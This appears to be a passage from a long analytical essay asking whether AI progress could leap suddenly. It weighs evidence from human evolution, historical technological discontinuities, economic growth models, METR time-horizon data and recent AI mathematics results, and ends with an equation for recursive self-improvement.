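One of Cannell's readers objected that this argument would also rule out humans' large lead over other animals. If brains are efficient and ability rises smoothly with computing power, a primate brain with three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's should be only somewhat better. Yet humans are far ahead of other animals, so a species can outstrip its rivals even when every brain involved is efficient.

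Cannell attributes humans' advantage over apes mostly to culture. He thinks humans without it are not much smarter than apes, and that the change from animals whose knowledge dies with them to animals that pass it on can happen only once. Other readers thought the passing on of knowledge could still improve a lot. Language transmits only part of what people know, so much of a great scientist's or engineer's skill is lost when they die. AI systems that can copy whole minds, or perhaps merge them, would lose much less. Cannell agreed about the loss but replied that people have already put most of their important knowledge into writing and computers.

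The objection works against the general argument from efficiency. Efficiency limits how much computation a brain can do per watt, but humans' lead over chimpanzees came largely from the knowledge their brains had to work with. Cannell's figures are a good reason to doubt a millionfold gain in a few days, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI systems that share everything they learn could advance much faster than people, who have to teach each other in words.

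### One case, and a slow one

The human jump was sudden only by the standards of evolution, since it took about six million years, or 240,000 generations. In the archaeological record that Lewis and Laland summarise, stone tools appear by about 2.5 million years ago, symmetrical hand-axes by 1.8 million, wooden spears by around 300,000, and more elaborate kits with needles and drills by about 40,000. Farming and industry came later, with no comparable growth in the brain. An observer who checked every thousand years would usually have seen no change. Whether an AI version of this process would take days or decades depends on how long each round lasts and how much it achieves, neither of which can be inferred from fossils and stone tools.

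Human evolution is also a single case, and not a random one. Only a species that has built a civilisation can ask how it happened, so the existence of humans is weak evidence of how often a bigger brain leads to one. Baboons, gorillas and elephants all have far larger brains than their distant ancestors, and none of them built a civilisation. The same caution applies to scale. The computing power used to train leading language models has recently tripled about every eight months. Computing power and neurons are not equivalent, but if a tripling were always enough to cross a threshold, AI would have had about nine chances to do so since 2020.

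Human evolution shows that a gradual process can produce an enormous difference in power between minds of similar design, which is a reason to doubt that the effects of AI will stay in proportion to its test scores. It is much weaker evidence that one AI project will leave the others behind. Chimpanzees could not learn what humans knew, whereas rival laboratories can read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and study each other's products. The winner six million years ago was also a population whose members kept copying one another, rather than a single brilliant ape.

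## Has technology advanced by jumps or by accumulation?

Human evolution is a single case, but we can compare hundreds of inventions in the history of technology. A sudden jump in AI would be less surprising if inventions have often put a technology decades ahead of its earlier trend. If progress has nearly always come from small gains by many people, those who expect a single threshold need to explain why AI would be different.

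### Measuring a jump in years

A discontinuity is a jump that puts a technology many years ahead of its earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, revised 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of warships to the price of books. According to the group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the project began with about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress. Some came from readers, friends and people hoping to claim a bounty, and others from online image searches for graphs that shot upwards. The group then looked for data on each suggestion and dropped many because it found none.

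To measure a jump, the researchers first estimate how fast the technology had been improving. They work out how many years the old trend would have needed to produce the new gain, then subtract the years that actually passed. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, provide a simple example. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record rises by about 0.41 kelvin a year after the discovery of superconductivity in 1911, and reaches 35 kelvin in 1986. A year later, a ceramic called YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconducted at 93 kelvin:

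$$\frac{93 - 35}{0.41} - 1 \approx 140 \text{ years}$$

AI Impacts calls a jump large if it equals at least a hundred years of earlier progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand well outside it. Of the 38 trends, 20 had a jump of at least ten years, 15 had a large one, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps. On average, these jumps accounted for only about 14 per cent of a trend's total progress, even though the group had looked for trends with jumps.

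### What the jumps have in common

Nuclear weapons produced one of the biggest jumps, worth about 7,000 years of earlier progress in energy per unit of weight. The AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that in 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, and that by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. (She adds that Fermi's pile, which Yudkowsky used as an analogy, illustrates a different kind of jump, from an inert pile to a highly reactive one.)

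*What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) attributes the jump in explosive power mainly to physics, since nuclear reactions release roughly a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones. Grace also argued that the first bomb could not have been weak, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. A reader disputed this, noting that impure plutonium can make a weak bomb and that the United States later built one with the force of ten tons of TNT.

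The bomb was much less of a jump in cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 including development. TNT itself cost about $10,400 a ton, though that figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, spent about 90 per cent of its money on factories and on producing the nuclear material. Even this jump needed an enormous industrial effort, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the United States.

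Before the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*, the cable delivered a 140-character message 2,085 years ahead of trend. But it took more than sixteen hours to transmit 98 words from Queen Victoria, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, calculates that a ship would have been quicker for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed within weeks, and a lasting one did not follow until 1866. AI Impacts also tracked the total capacity of transatlantic cables from 1956 and found no jump of ten or more years ahead of trend.

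Both cases were jumps on a narrow measure, which is typical. When AI Impacts (2015) sorted its trends by type, it found large jumps in 11 of the 16 that measured a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, but none in the six that measured how well a product did its main job. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this is because people search hard for improvements in what they care about most, and usually find plenty of small ones. This supports Christiano's argument that competition makes progress smoother, although six trends is a very small sample.

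Some jumps also came from steady progress that had gone unused. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but they couldn't set the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly that far. The first non-stop crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. The range needed to cross was a real threshold, and anyone following the progress of aeroplanes could have predicted that they would reach it.

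A jump often marks the start of faster progress. After 1986 the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about fourteen times the old pace. Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. But progress can also stall after a jump. Egyptian builders raised the record for the tallest structure from 13 metres to 146.5 metres in about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

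### How common are jumps?

The 12 trends with large, robust jumps make up 32 per cent of the total, but AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper bound because it picked technologies that people already suspected of jumping. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid this selection bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Twelve of them seemed to show a big discontinuity. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which is a guess, the rate is about 8 per cent. This figure is also rough, because the author relied mostly on encyclopaedia articles and personal judgement.

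The result also depends on what shape of curve the researchers expect. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in warship size. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that accelerating curve. That curve reached infinite ship size by the late 1860s, yet nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for some forty years.

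A reader of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected that searching for smooth trends is worthless because anyone with enough measures to choose from can probably find a smooth one. The search still has some value, since a smooth measure that people were already tracking would have given them warning. But a smooth trend may not help people who are behind. A reader of *A prior for technological discontinuities* asked whether progress in large ships had looked continuous to the Aztecs. Shipbuilding had improved gradually in Europe, but the Aztecs saw none of that progress before the ships arrived in Mexico.

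None of these studies tests the FOOM argument directly, because the technologies they cover, such as a ceramic that superconducts at 93 kelvin, do not develop their own successors. The studies show that large jumps happen often enough to make a jump in AI believable, but they did not measure how long the people behind a jump stayed ahead of their rivals.

### Taking the steam engine apart

*Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, first published on the AI Impacts blog, proposes that the first version of a new device is almost always terrible. Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. A reader offered the steam engine as the best example of the pattern.

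Denis Papin and Thomas Savery built steam devices in the 1690s that were nearly useless. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built the first engine that sold. It filled a cylinder with steam, then sprayed in cold water to condense it, so outside air pressure pushed the piston down. Because each stroke cooled the cylinder and the next had to reheat it, the engine burned so much coal that it was mainly useful for pumping water out of coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing.

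Around 1770 John Smeaton roughly doubled the efficiency of the Newcomen steam engine by testing different proportions for its parts, without any new principle. In 1765 James Watt had thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which would let the cylinder stay hot and roughly halve coal use again. But Watt's engine did not work well at full size until about ten years later, when the ironmaster John Wilkinson bored an accurate cylinder using a method he had developed for making cannon. In the 1780s gears and a speed governor made the engine suitable for driving mills. Around 1800 Richard Trevithick used high-pressure steam, which made engines small enough to move themselves, but his 1804 locomotive was so heavy that it broke its iron rails.

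Watt's condenser, the usual candidate for the decisive step in the steam engine's development, was of little use without Wilkinson's cylinders, and Trevithick's locomotive had no condenser. If there were thresholds, there were several, and they were commercial. As engines needed less coal for the same work, they became worth using at coal mines, then at mills far from the mines, and finally on rails.

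The steam engine was also part of a feedback loop. It drained mines, the mines supplied cheaper coal, and cheap coal helped ironworks make parts for more engines. Each cycle ran through several industries and took decades. Watt's firm held a patent until 1800 but never gained a large lead over its rivals. After the patent expired, engineers at Cornish mines began to publish monthly reports on their engines' performance, and over the next few decades they built engines much more efficient than Watt's.

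Even a famous invention may add little to a whole economy's growth. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites the economic historian Robert Fogel, who found that American railways had little effect on growth because they were only somewhat better than canals and roads. According to the same essay, trend growth in output per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3 per cent a year, despite electricity, computers and the internet.

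### More people, more ideas

Over a much longer period, growth has sped up enormously. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained this with two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. If *A* is the level of technology, *p* the population and *g* the research productivity of one person, then

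$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = g\,p$$

so a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. The second assumption comes from the economist Thomas Malthus: better technology feeds more people instead of making each person richer. Together, they imply that the growth rate of the population is proportional to its size, which means that each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

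| Year | World population | Growth per year from that date |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| 5000 BC | 5 million | 0.034% |
| 4000 BC | 7 million | 0.069% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% |
| 1750 | 720 million | 0.45% |
| 1960 | 3,019 million | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 million | 1.8% |

These figures, from Kremer's data, roughly fit the prediction until the 1960s. Between 1750 and 1960, for example, population and its growth rate both rose a little more than fourfold. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that technology changed faster in those that started with larger populations. There are very few such societies, and they differed in many ways besides population.

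Separate evidence supports the Malthusian assumption. The economists Ashraf and Galor compared countries between the years 1 and 1500 and found that better technology and more productive land led to denser populations but had no significant effect on living standards.

In Kremer's model, people produce ideas, and ideas make it possible to feed more people. This feedback loop speeds up smoothly, with no threshold, for as long as both effects continue. It runs through the whole human population, so it gives no single group a runaway lead.

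### Were farming and industry thresholds?

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) describes the same history as a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the last. In the version Hanson prefers, the world economy doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. The industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, though the economy as a whole was still doubling about every 15 years because the transition was incomplete. Each mode was more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the next change is of similar size, the economy will double every one to two and a half weeks. The very fast growth that Hanson suggested in the 2008 debate comes from this estimate.

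That forecast depends heavily on the choice of model. Hanson also fitted a simpler model with four modes instead of three, and its average error was almost the same, 1.8 per cent against 1.7. In the simpler model, the next doubling time could be anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years.

Hanson's most natural explanation for a new growth mode is that the whole economy must reach some minimum size, density or level of technology before faster growth is possible. Kremer's table gives this some support for farming. Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, the population grew by three-quarters while its growth rate rose about fifteenfold, far more than in proportion. During the industrial period, the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population. Hanson's fit also shows a sharp change to farming, which replaced hunting because the two competed for land and labour. The change to industry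 was more gradual because industry and farming helped each other.

So in these data, farming may count as a threshold and industry probably does not. But population figures for 10,000 BC are very uncertain, and a modest error could change the result. The sharp change also took thousands of years. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently, and none of their societies ended up controlling the world.

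### The slowdown since the 1960s

World economic growth slowed from an average of more than 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 3 per cent a year in the 2010s. The economy doubled about three times over this period, although in earlier history three doublings had always brought faster growth.

Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. Kremer's table includes a very long slowdown, in which population growth fell from about 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 200 BC and did not return to that rate until after AD 1000. The population did not double in those twelve centuries, so the recent slowdown has taken fewer years but spanned more doublings. If Kremer is right that more people bring more ideas, progress depends on the size of the economy rather than on the passage of time.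 Doublings are then the better measure, and the recent slowdown is the more unusual of the two.

Slower population growth accounts directly for less than half of the fall in output growth. As people got richer they had fewer children, and population growth fell from 2 per cent a year in the 1960s to a little under 1.2 per cent in the 2010s. The rest of the fall came from slower growth in output per person, which dropped from roughly 3 per cent a year to just under 2.

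Population could explain that part too. Kremer describes the economist Charles Jones's variant of the model, in which each discovery makes the next percentage gain harder. In the long run, technology improves at a rate proportional to the population's growth rate rather than its size. Population growth and growth per person both fell by about two-fifths, as the variant predicts. The match is probably partly luck. In the 1960s Europe and Japan were still catching up with the United States, which raised world growth without requiring new ideas. The number of researchers also grew much faster than the population.

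### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues tested this directly in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate that a given amount of research produces:

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

Bloom and colleagues estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Their best-known case is Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35 per cent a year. That pace held from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort behind it rose eighteenfold, so research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year. This is the decline Thorstad cites. They found similar declines in crop yields and medicine. For the American economy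 as a whole, research productivity has halved about every 13 years since the 1930s.

This is strong evidence against the idea that better technology automatically makes the next improvement easier. Chip designers used ever better computers throughout the period, but still needed far more people to keep up the same pace. But the decline is in percentage growth per researcher. Because each doubling adds as many transistors as all the earlier ones together, a researcher in 2014 added far more transistors than one in 1971.

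Moore's law also kept going for more than forty years because the industry kept hiring. Chipmakers changed their materials and methods several times, and the trend stayed smooth. This fits the bottleneck view well, because engineers met a long series of obstacles and firms paid more and more people to remove them. Whether progress speeds up or slows down then depends on how quickly the number of researchers can grow and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

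### No earlier case of machine researchers

No earlier technology replaced researchers. Steam engines replaced muscle, and computers replaced the people who did calculations by hand, but humans still chose the problems, came up with the ideas and judged the results. *A prior for technological discontinuities* acknowledges that its estimates might apply only while humans do the research.

The same limit applies to the evidence on growth. In Kremer's loop, better technology led to a larger population, which produced more ideas. The loop weakened once prosperity no longer led to larger families. If machines could do research, an economy could again turn its output into new researchers by building more computers. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* reports that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth if machines can substitute very effectively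 for human labour.

The loop would also run faster. Raising and educating a human researcher takes about 25 years, but a company can copy a trained AI in minutes if it has spare chips. The slow pace of past growth is therefore a poor guide to how long one round of AI research would take. The evidence that ideas get harder to find is more relevant, because machine researchers would have to solve the same problems.

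## Do AI abilities arrive suddenly?

Both sides of the debate now cite AI's own track record. Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly, while the broadest measures of progress have risen fairly smoothly for years. These observations are more compatible than they seem, because steady improvement at each step of a job can suddenly make it possible to complete the whole job.

### Small gains in reliability

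Suppose a job takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If an AI gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it finishes the job with probability *p*⁵⁰.

| Reliability per step | Success on a 50-step job | Success on a 500-step job |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | Practically zero |
| 99% | About 60% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | About 95% | About 60% |

Going from 90 to 99 per cent accuracy on single steps looks like a modest gain, but it turns a useless product into a valuable one for a customer with a 50-step job where every step must succeed. If the error rate starts at 10 per cent and halves every seven months, success on that job rises from 0.5 per cent to 8, then 28, then 53 per cent in 21 months. A customer who tried the AI at the start and came back two years later would probably think it had changed in kind, even though it had only improved steadily.

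The last column is evidence against a single decisive moment. An AI that has become good at 50-step jobs still fails almost every 500-step job, so each job has its own threshold, and AI crosses the thresholds for longer jobs later. The thresholds would coincide only if most valuable jobs were about equally long or all required the same missing ability.

Real AI agents behave roughly like this. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, analysed tests by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. The results fit a simple rule, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. If *t* is the task's length in human time and *h* the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, then

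$$\text{chance of success} = 2^{-t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a 50 per cent chance becomes 25 per cent. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would reach 80 per cent only on tasks of about 20 minutes, and 99 per cent only on tasks of under a minute.

The rule is only approximate, partly because a task has no fixed number of steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Some steps also matter far more than others. The paper describes a run of 98 actions in which only two, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent.

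Agents can also correct their own mistakes. An agent that gets 90 per cent of steps right but repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes does as well as one that gets 99 per cent right the first time. There is some evidence that this skill has improved. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) examined failed runs by two OpenAI models. In 12 of 31 failures, the older model, a version of GPT-4, kept repeating an action that didn't work. The newer one, o1, did so in 2 of 32.

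### The last missing part

Self-correction helps an AI agent little until the agent can nearly do the steps of a task, and then it helps a great deal. Many abilities similarly depend on others to be useful. Suppose a job needs ten abilities, and an AI's chance of success is the product of its reliability at each. If it is 95 per cent reliable at nine of them and 5 per cent at the tenth, it succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. Raising the tenth to 95 per cent increases its success rate to 60 per cent. The same improvement would have made no noticeable difference while the other nine were still poor.

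METR's results suggest that AI models fail at tasks partly because they lack abilities and partly because they make random slips. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would succeed all six times on about one task in 64, rather than a third of them.

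Many bottlenecks can therefore look like one threshold. If engineers have quietly removed nine bottlenecks, people will credit the removal of the tenth with the whole gain. Yudkowsky's analogy of a telephone number, which is useless until the last digit is right, fits this account as well as his own.

The pace of progress after a jump is more informative than the jump itself. If bottlenecks explain the jump, progress should slow afterwards until someone improves something else, whereas in a runaway it would speed up. In the example, even a perfect tenth ability would raise success only to 63 per cent, because the other nine would then limit it.

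### Emergent abilities and the choice of measure

Researchers debated a version of this question in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. In one example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic problems such as three-digit addition, but a version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did much better.

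Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came largely from the scoring. A test that accepts only a completely correct answer gives no credit for getting most of the digits right. When they gave partial credit, the same models improved smoothly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under just two all-or-nothing measures. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough measure.

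The arithmetic is the same as for the 50-step job, with digits in place of steps. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that scores can jump without a sudden change inside the model. But all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, since every digit on an invoice has to be correct.

More recent work has measured whole tasks instead of test questions and found much the same thing. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, written in August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) looked back at reasons to expect very fast progress that year, especially on programming tasks that a computer can check. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and had completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Progress was somewhat faster than before, but Greenblatt saw no very large jumps.

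The time-horizon measure can still show a jump when ability improves steadily. The statistician William Fithian analyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. A steadily improving model's time horizon will therefore rise quickly through this range, although its ability has changed little. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

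Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no measure on which one unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Without one, nobody can establish that AI in general is improving exponentially or slowing down. "Sudden" has a definite meaning only for a particular measure or use.

### AlphaGo and two steadier curves

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is the best example of a jump that did not depend on all-or-nothing scoring. In 2014 the best programs still needed a head start of about four stones to beat a strong professional. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil in October 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. By DeepMind's own Elo ratings, it gained about 600 points between the two matches, which implies odds of roughly thirty to one in a game against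 the earlier version. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, was rated about 1,400 points higher still in October 2017.

Nothing in the record of general-purpose AI looks quite like that. METR's main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The figures below come from Kwa and colleagues for GPT-2, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) for the next four models, and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) for the last.

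| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | Not given |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

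The horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, but about every 131 days from 2023. Growth has sped up without a sudden jump. Claude Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after its predecessor with more than twice the horizon, and in March its result made a January forecast by Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, look much too cautious. Even so, AI Impacts' method for measuring discontinuities puts this increase only about eleven weeks ahead of the trend since 2023, and the uncertainty in the estimates is larger than the increase.

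By May 2026 models were nearing the limit of what the test could measure, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Extrapolating the 131-day doubling from February would put the best public models at roughly 50 hours by late November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

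The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, allowed for errors in the human times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

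Real work is also harder than the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from whose time METR counts. When Kwa and colleagues tested fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and AI performance matched the contractors' times. A task that takes a newcomer a day may take the employee who normally does it an hour. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. If that continues, it will be a more serious objection, because it concerns the trend.

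The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so that models which never took the same tests can be compared on one scale. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, released about fourteen months later, at 150, which implies a pace of roughly 18 points a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study which estimates that Anthropic's models have climbed the index about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and the comparison assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as one lower down.

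A change of pace on the index can accompany a much larger change in usefulness. By Anthropic's count, Claude was leading less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and more than 26 per cent by August. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise concludes that a moderate rise in the index brought a big rise in the amount of research work AI could do. The reliability example would lead us to expect this pattern, which here played out over months.

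### From contest problems to famous proofs

Mathematics has changed faster than almost any other field. Patel lists the stages in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). In 2023 a language model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 it could barely solve any high-school competition problems. In 2025 AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 it was solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though some of these had perhaps received little attention. In the autumn an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar Millennium Prize.

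Early progress was more gradual than this list suggests. In 2024, DeepMind's specialised systems reached the silver-medal standard at the Olympiad, one point short of gold. But the Millennium problem came only about fifteen months after the gold medal.

AI abilities can seem to arrive suddenly partly because some become useful only past a certain level. A machine that solves an Olympiad problem adds nothing to mathematics, because the organisers already have the answer. Its work becomes valuable to mathematicians when it goes beyond what people already know, so they barely notice the years of improvement before that. AI's usefulness in AI research should grow more gradually, because an assistant far weaker than the best researchers can still save them time by writing code and running experiments.

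Earlier in the year, Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. He changed his mind in large part because of the advance in mathematics. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Toby Ord objects that he sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability. He thinks the gap matters even less in AI research, because AI companies mainly want methods that work, whereas mathematicians want to understand something. Working through possible training methods could therefore be very profitable, even though working through random conjectures does little for mathematics.

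Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. He draws on conversations with the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier, since many researchers had already seen the value of its main ingredient. A persistent machine that connects ideas from neighbouring fields might have found the combination sooner. This is plausible, but the right ingredients are much easier to pick out in hindsight, and the machine would also have had to test a great many combinations and recognise the one that mattered.

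### Is mathematics a fair guide to AI research?

The two fields differ most in testing. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation and almost no chance of error, which makes even an unreliable prover useful. The AI that succeeds at a 50-step job only 0.5 per cent of the time has about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts, and the checker will find that success. Without a checker, somebody has to look for one good answer among hundreds of bad ones. Such checking also makes reinforcement learning easier, because every attempt gets a clear reward. Go had the same advantage, since the rules determine who has won.

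Some results in AI research can be checked quickly, such as whether a program runs faster or how often a small model makes errors. But a method that helps a small model may fail in a large one, and Forethought estimates that training a leading model takes about three months, so making 500 attempts at that scale is impractical. Davidson points out that much progress may depend on methods whose benefits appear only at larger scales. Lambert also worries that a better score may not mean a more useful model.

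For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a task that is part of real AI research and can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks.

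Patel concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, and he rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. Well-informed people also draw different conclusions from the same progress. In a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent.

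Mathematics seems to me a good guide to the parts of AI research whose results can be scored easily and reliably, but a poor guide to deciding what to try and what to measure. If people are eventually needed only for those decisions, AI research could speed up sharply once machines can make them well, even if machines gain that ability gradually. We can infer little from today's failures about how soon that might happen, because an AI that produced a useful evaluation once in 200 attempts would probably score zero on a small test, as would an AI that was far from being able to produce one.

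## When a feedback loop accelerates

If machines take over AI research, each improvement they find also makes them better researchers. Progress could still slow down as the easy improvements run out. Which effect is stronger depends on how two numbers compare.

### One equation, three kinds of growth

Let *A* stand for the level of AI technology and *dA/dt* for the rate at which it rises. Models of self-improvement commonly make that rate depend on a power of the level already reached:

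$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{p}$$

The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent, *p*, determines how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. When *A* doubles, the rate of progress rises by a factor of 2ᵖ. The next doubling requires a gain twice as large as the last, so it takes 2¹⁻ᵖ times as long. Each doubling therefore takes longer than the last if *p* is below one, the same time if *p* is exactly one (exponential growth), and less time if *p* is above one.

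Suppose *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.7 a year, so that technology initially grows at a rate of 70 per cent a year whatever the exponent. For any *p* other than one, the number of years needed to reach a level *N* is

$$t = \frac{1 - N^{\,1-p}}{k\,(p-1)}$$

| Growth exponent *p* | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Thousandfold gain | Infinite level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.7 months | 44 months | 21 years | Never |
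| 0.99 | 11.9 months | 12.7 months | 10.2 years | Never |
| 1 | 11.9 months | 11.9 months | 9.9 years | Never |
| 1.01 | 11.8 months | 11.1 months | 9.5 years | After 143 years |
| 1.2 | 11.1 months | 3.2 months | 5.3 years | After 7.1 years |

Exponents of 0.99 and 1.01 lead to much more similar histories than 0.8 and 1.2 do. At 1.01, the first doubling takes only about two and a half days less than at 0.99, and a thousandfold gain comes only eight months sooner. The threshold at one is real, because technology reaches infinity only if the exponent is above it, but someone living through the crossing would hardly notice it. Growth below the threshold can also be very fast. With an exponent of 0.99, technology would still improve by a factor of about 10³⁰ in 143 years.

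### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent combines two effects that economists have studied for decades. In the model that Jones developed from work like Kremer's, new ideas depend on the number of researchers, *L*, and on how much people have already discovered:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

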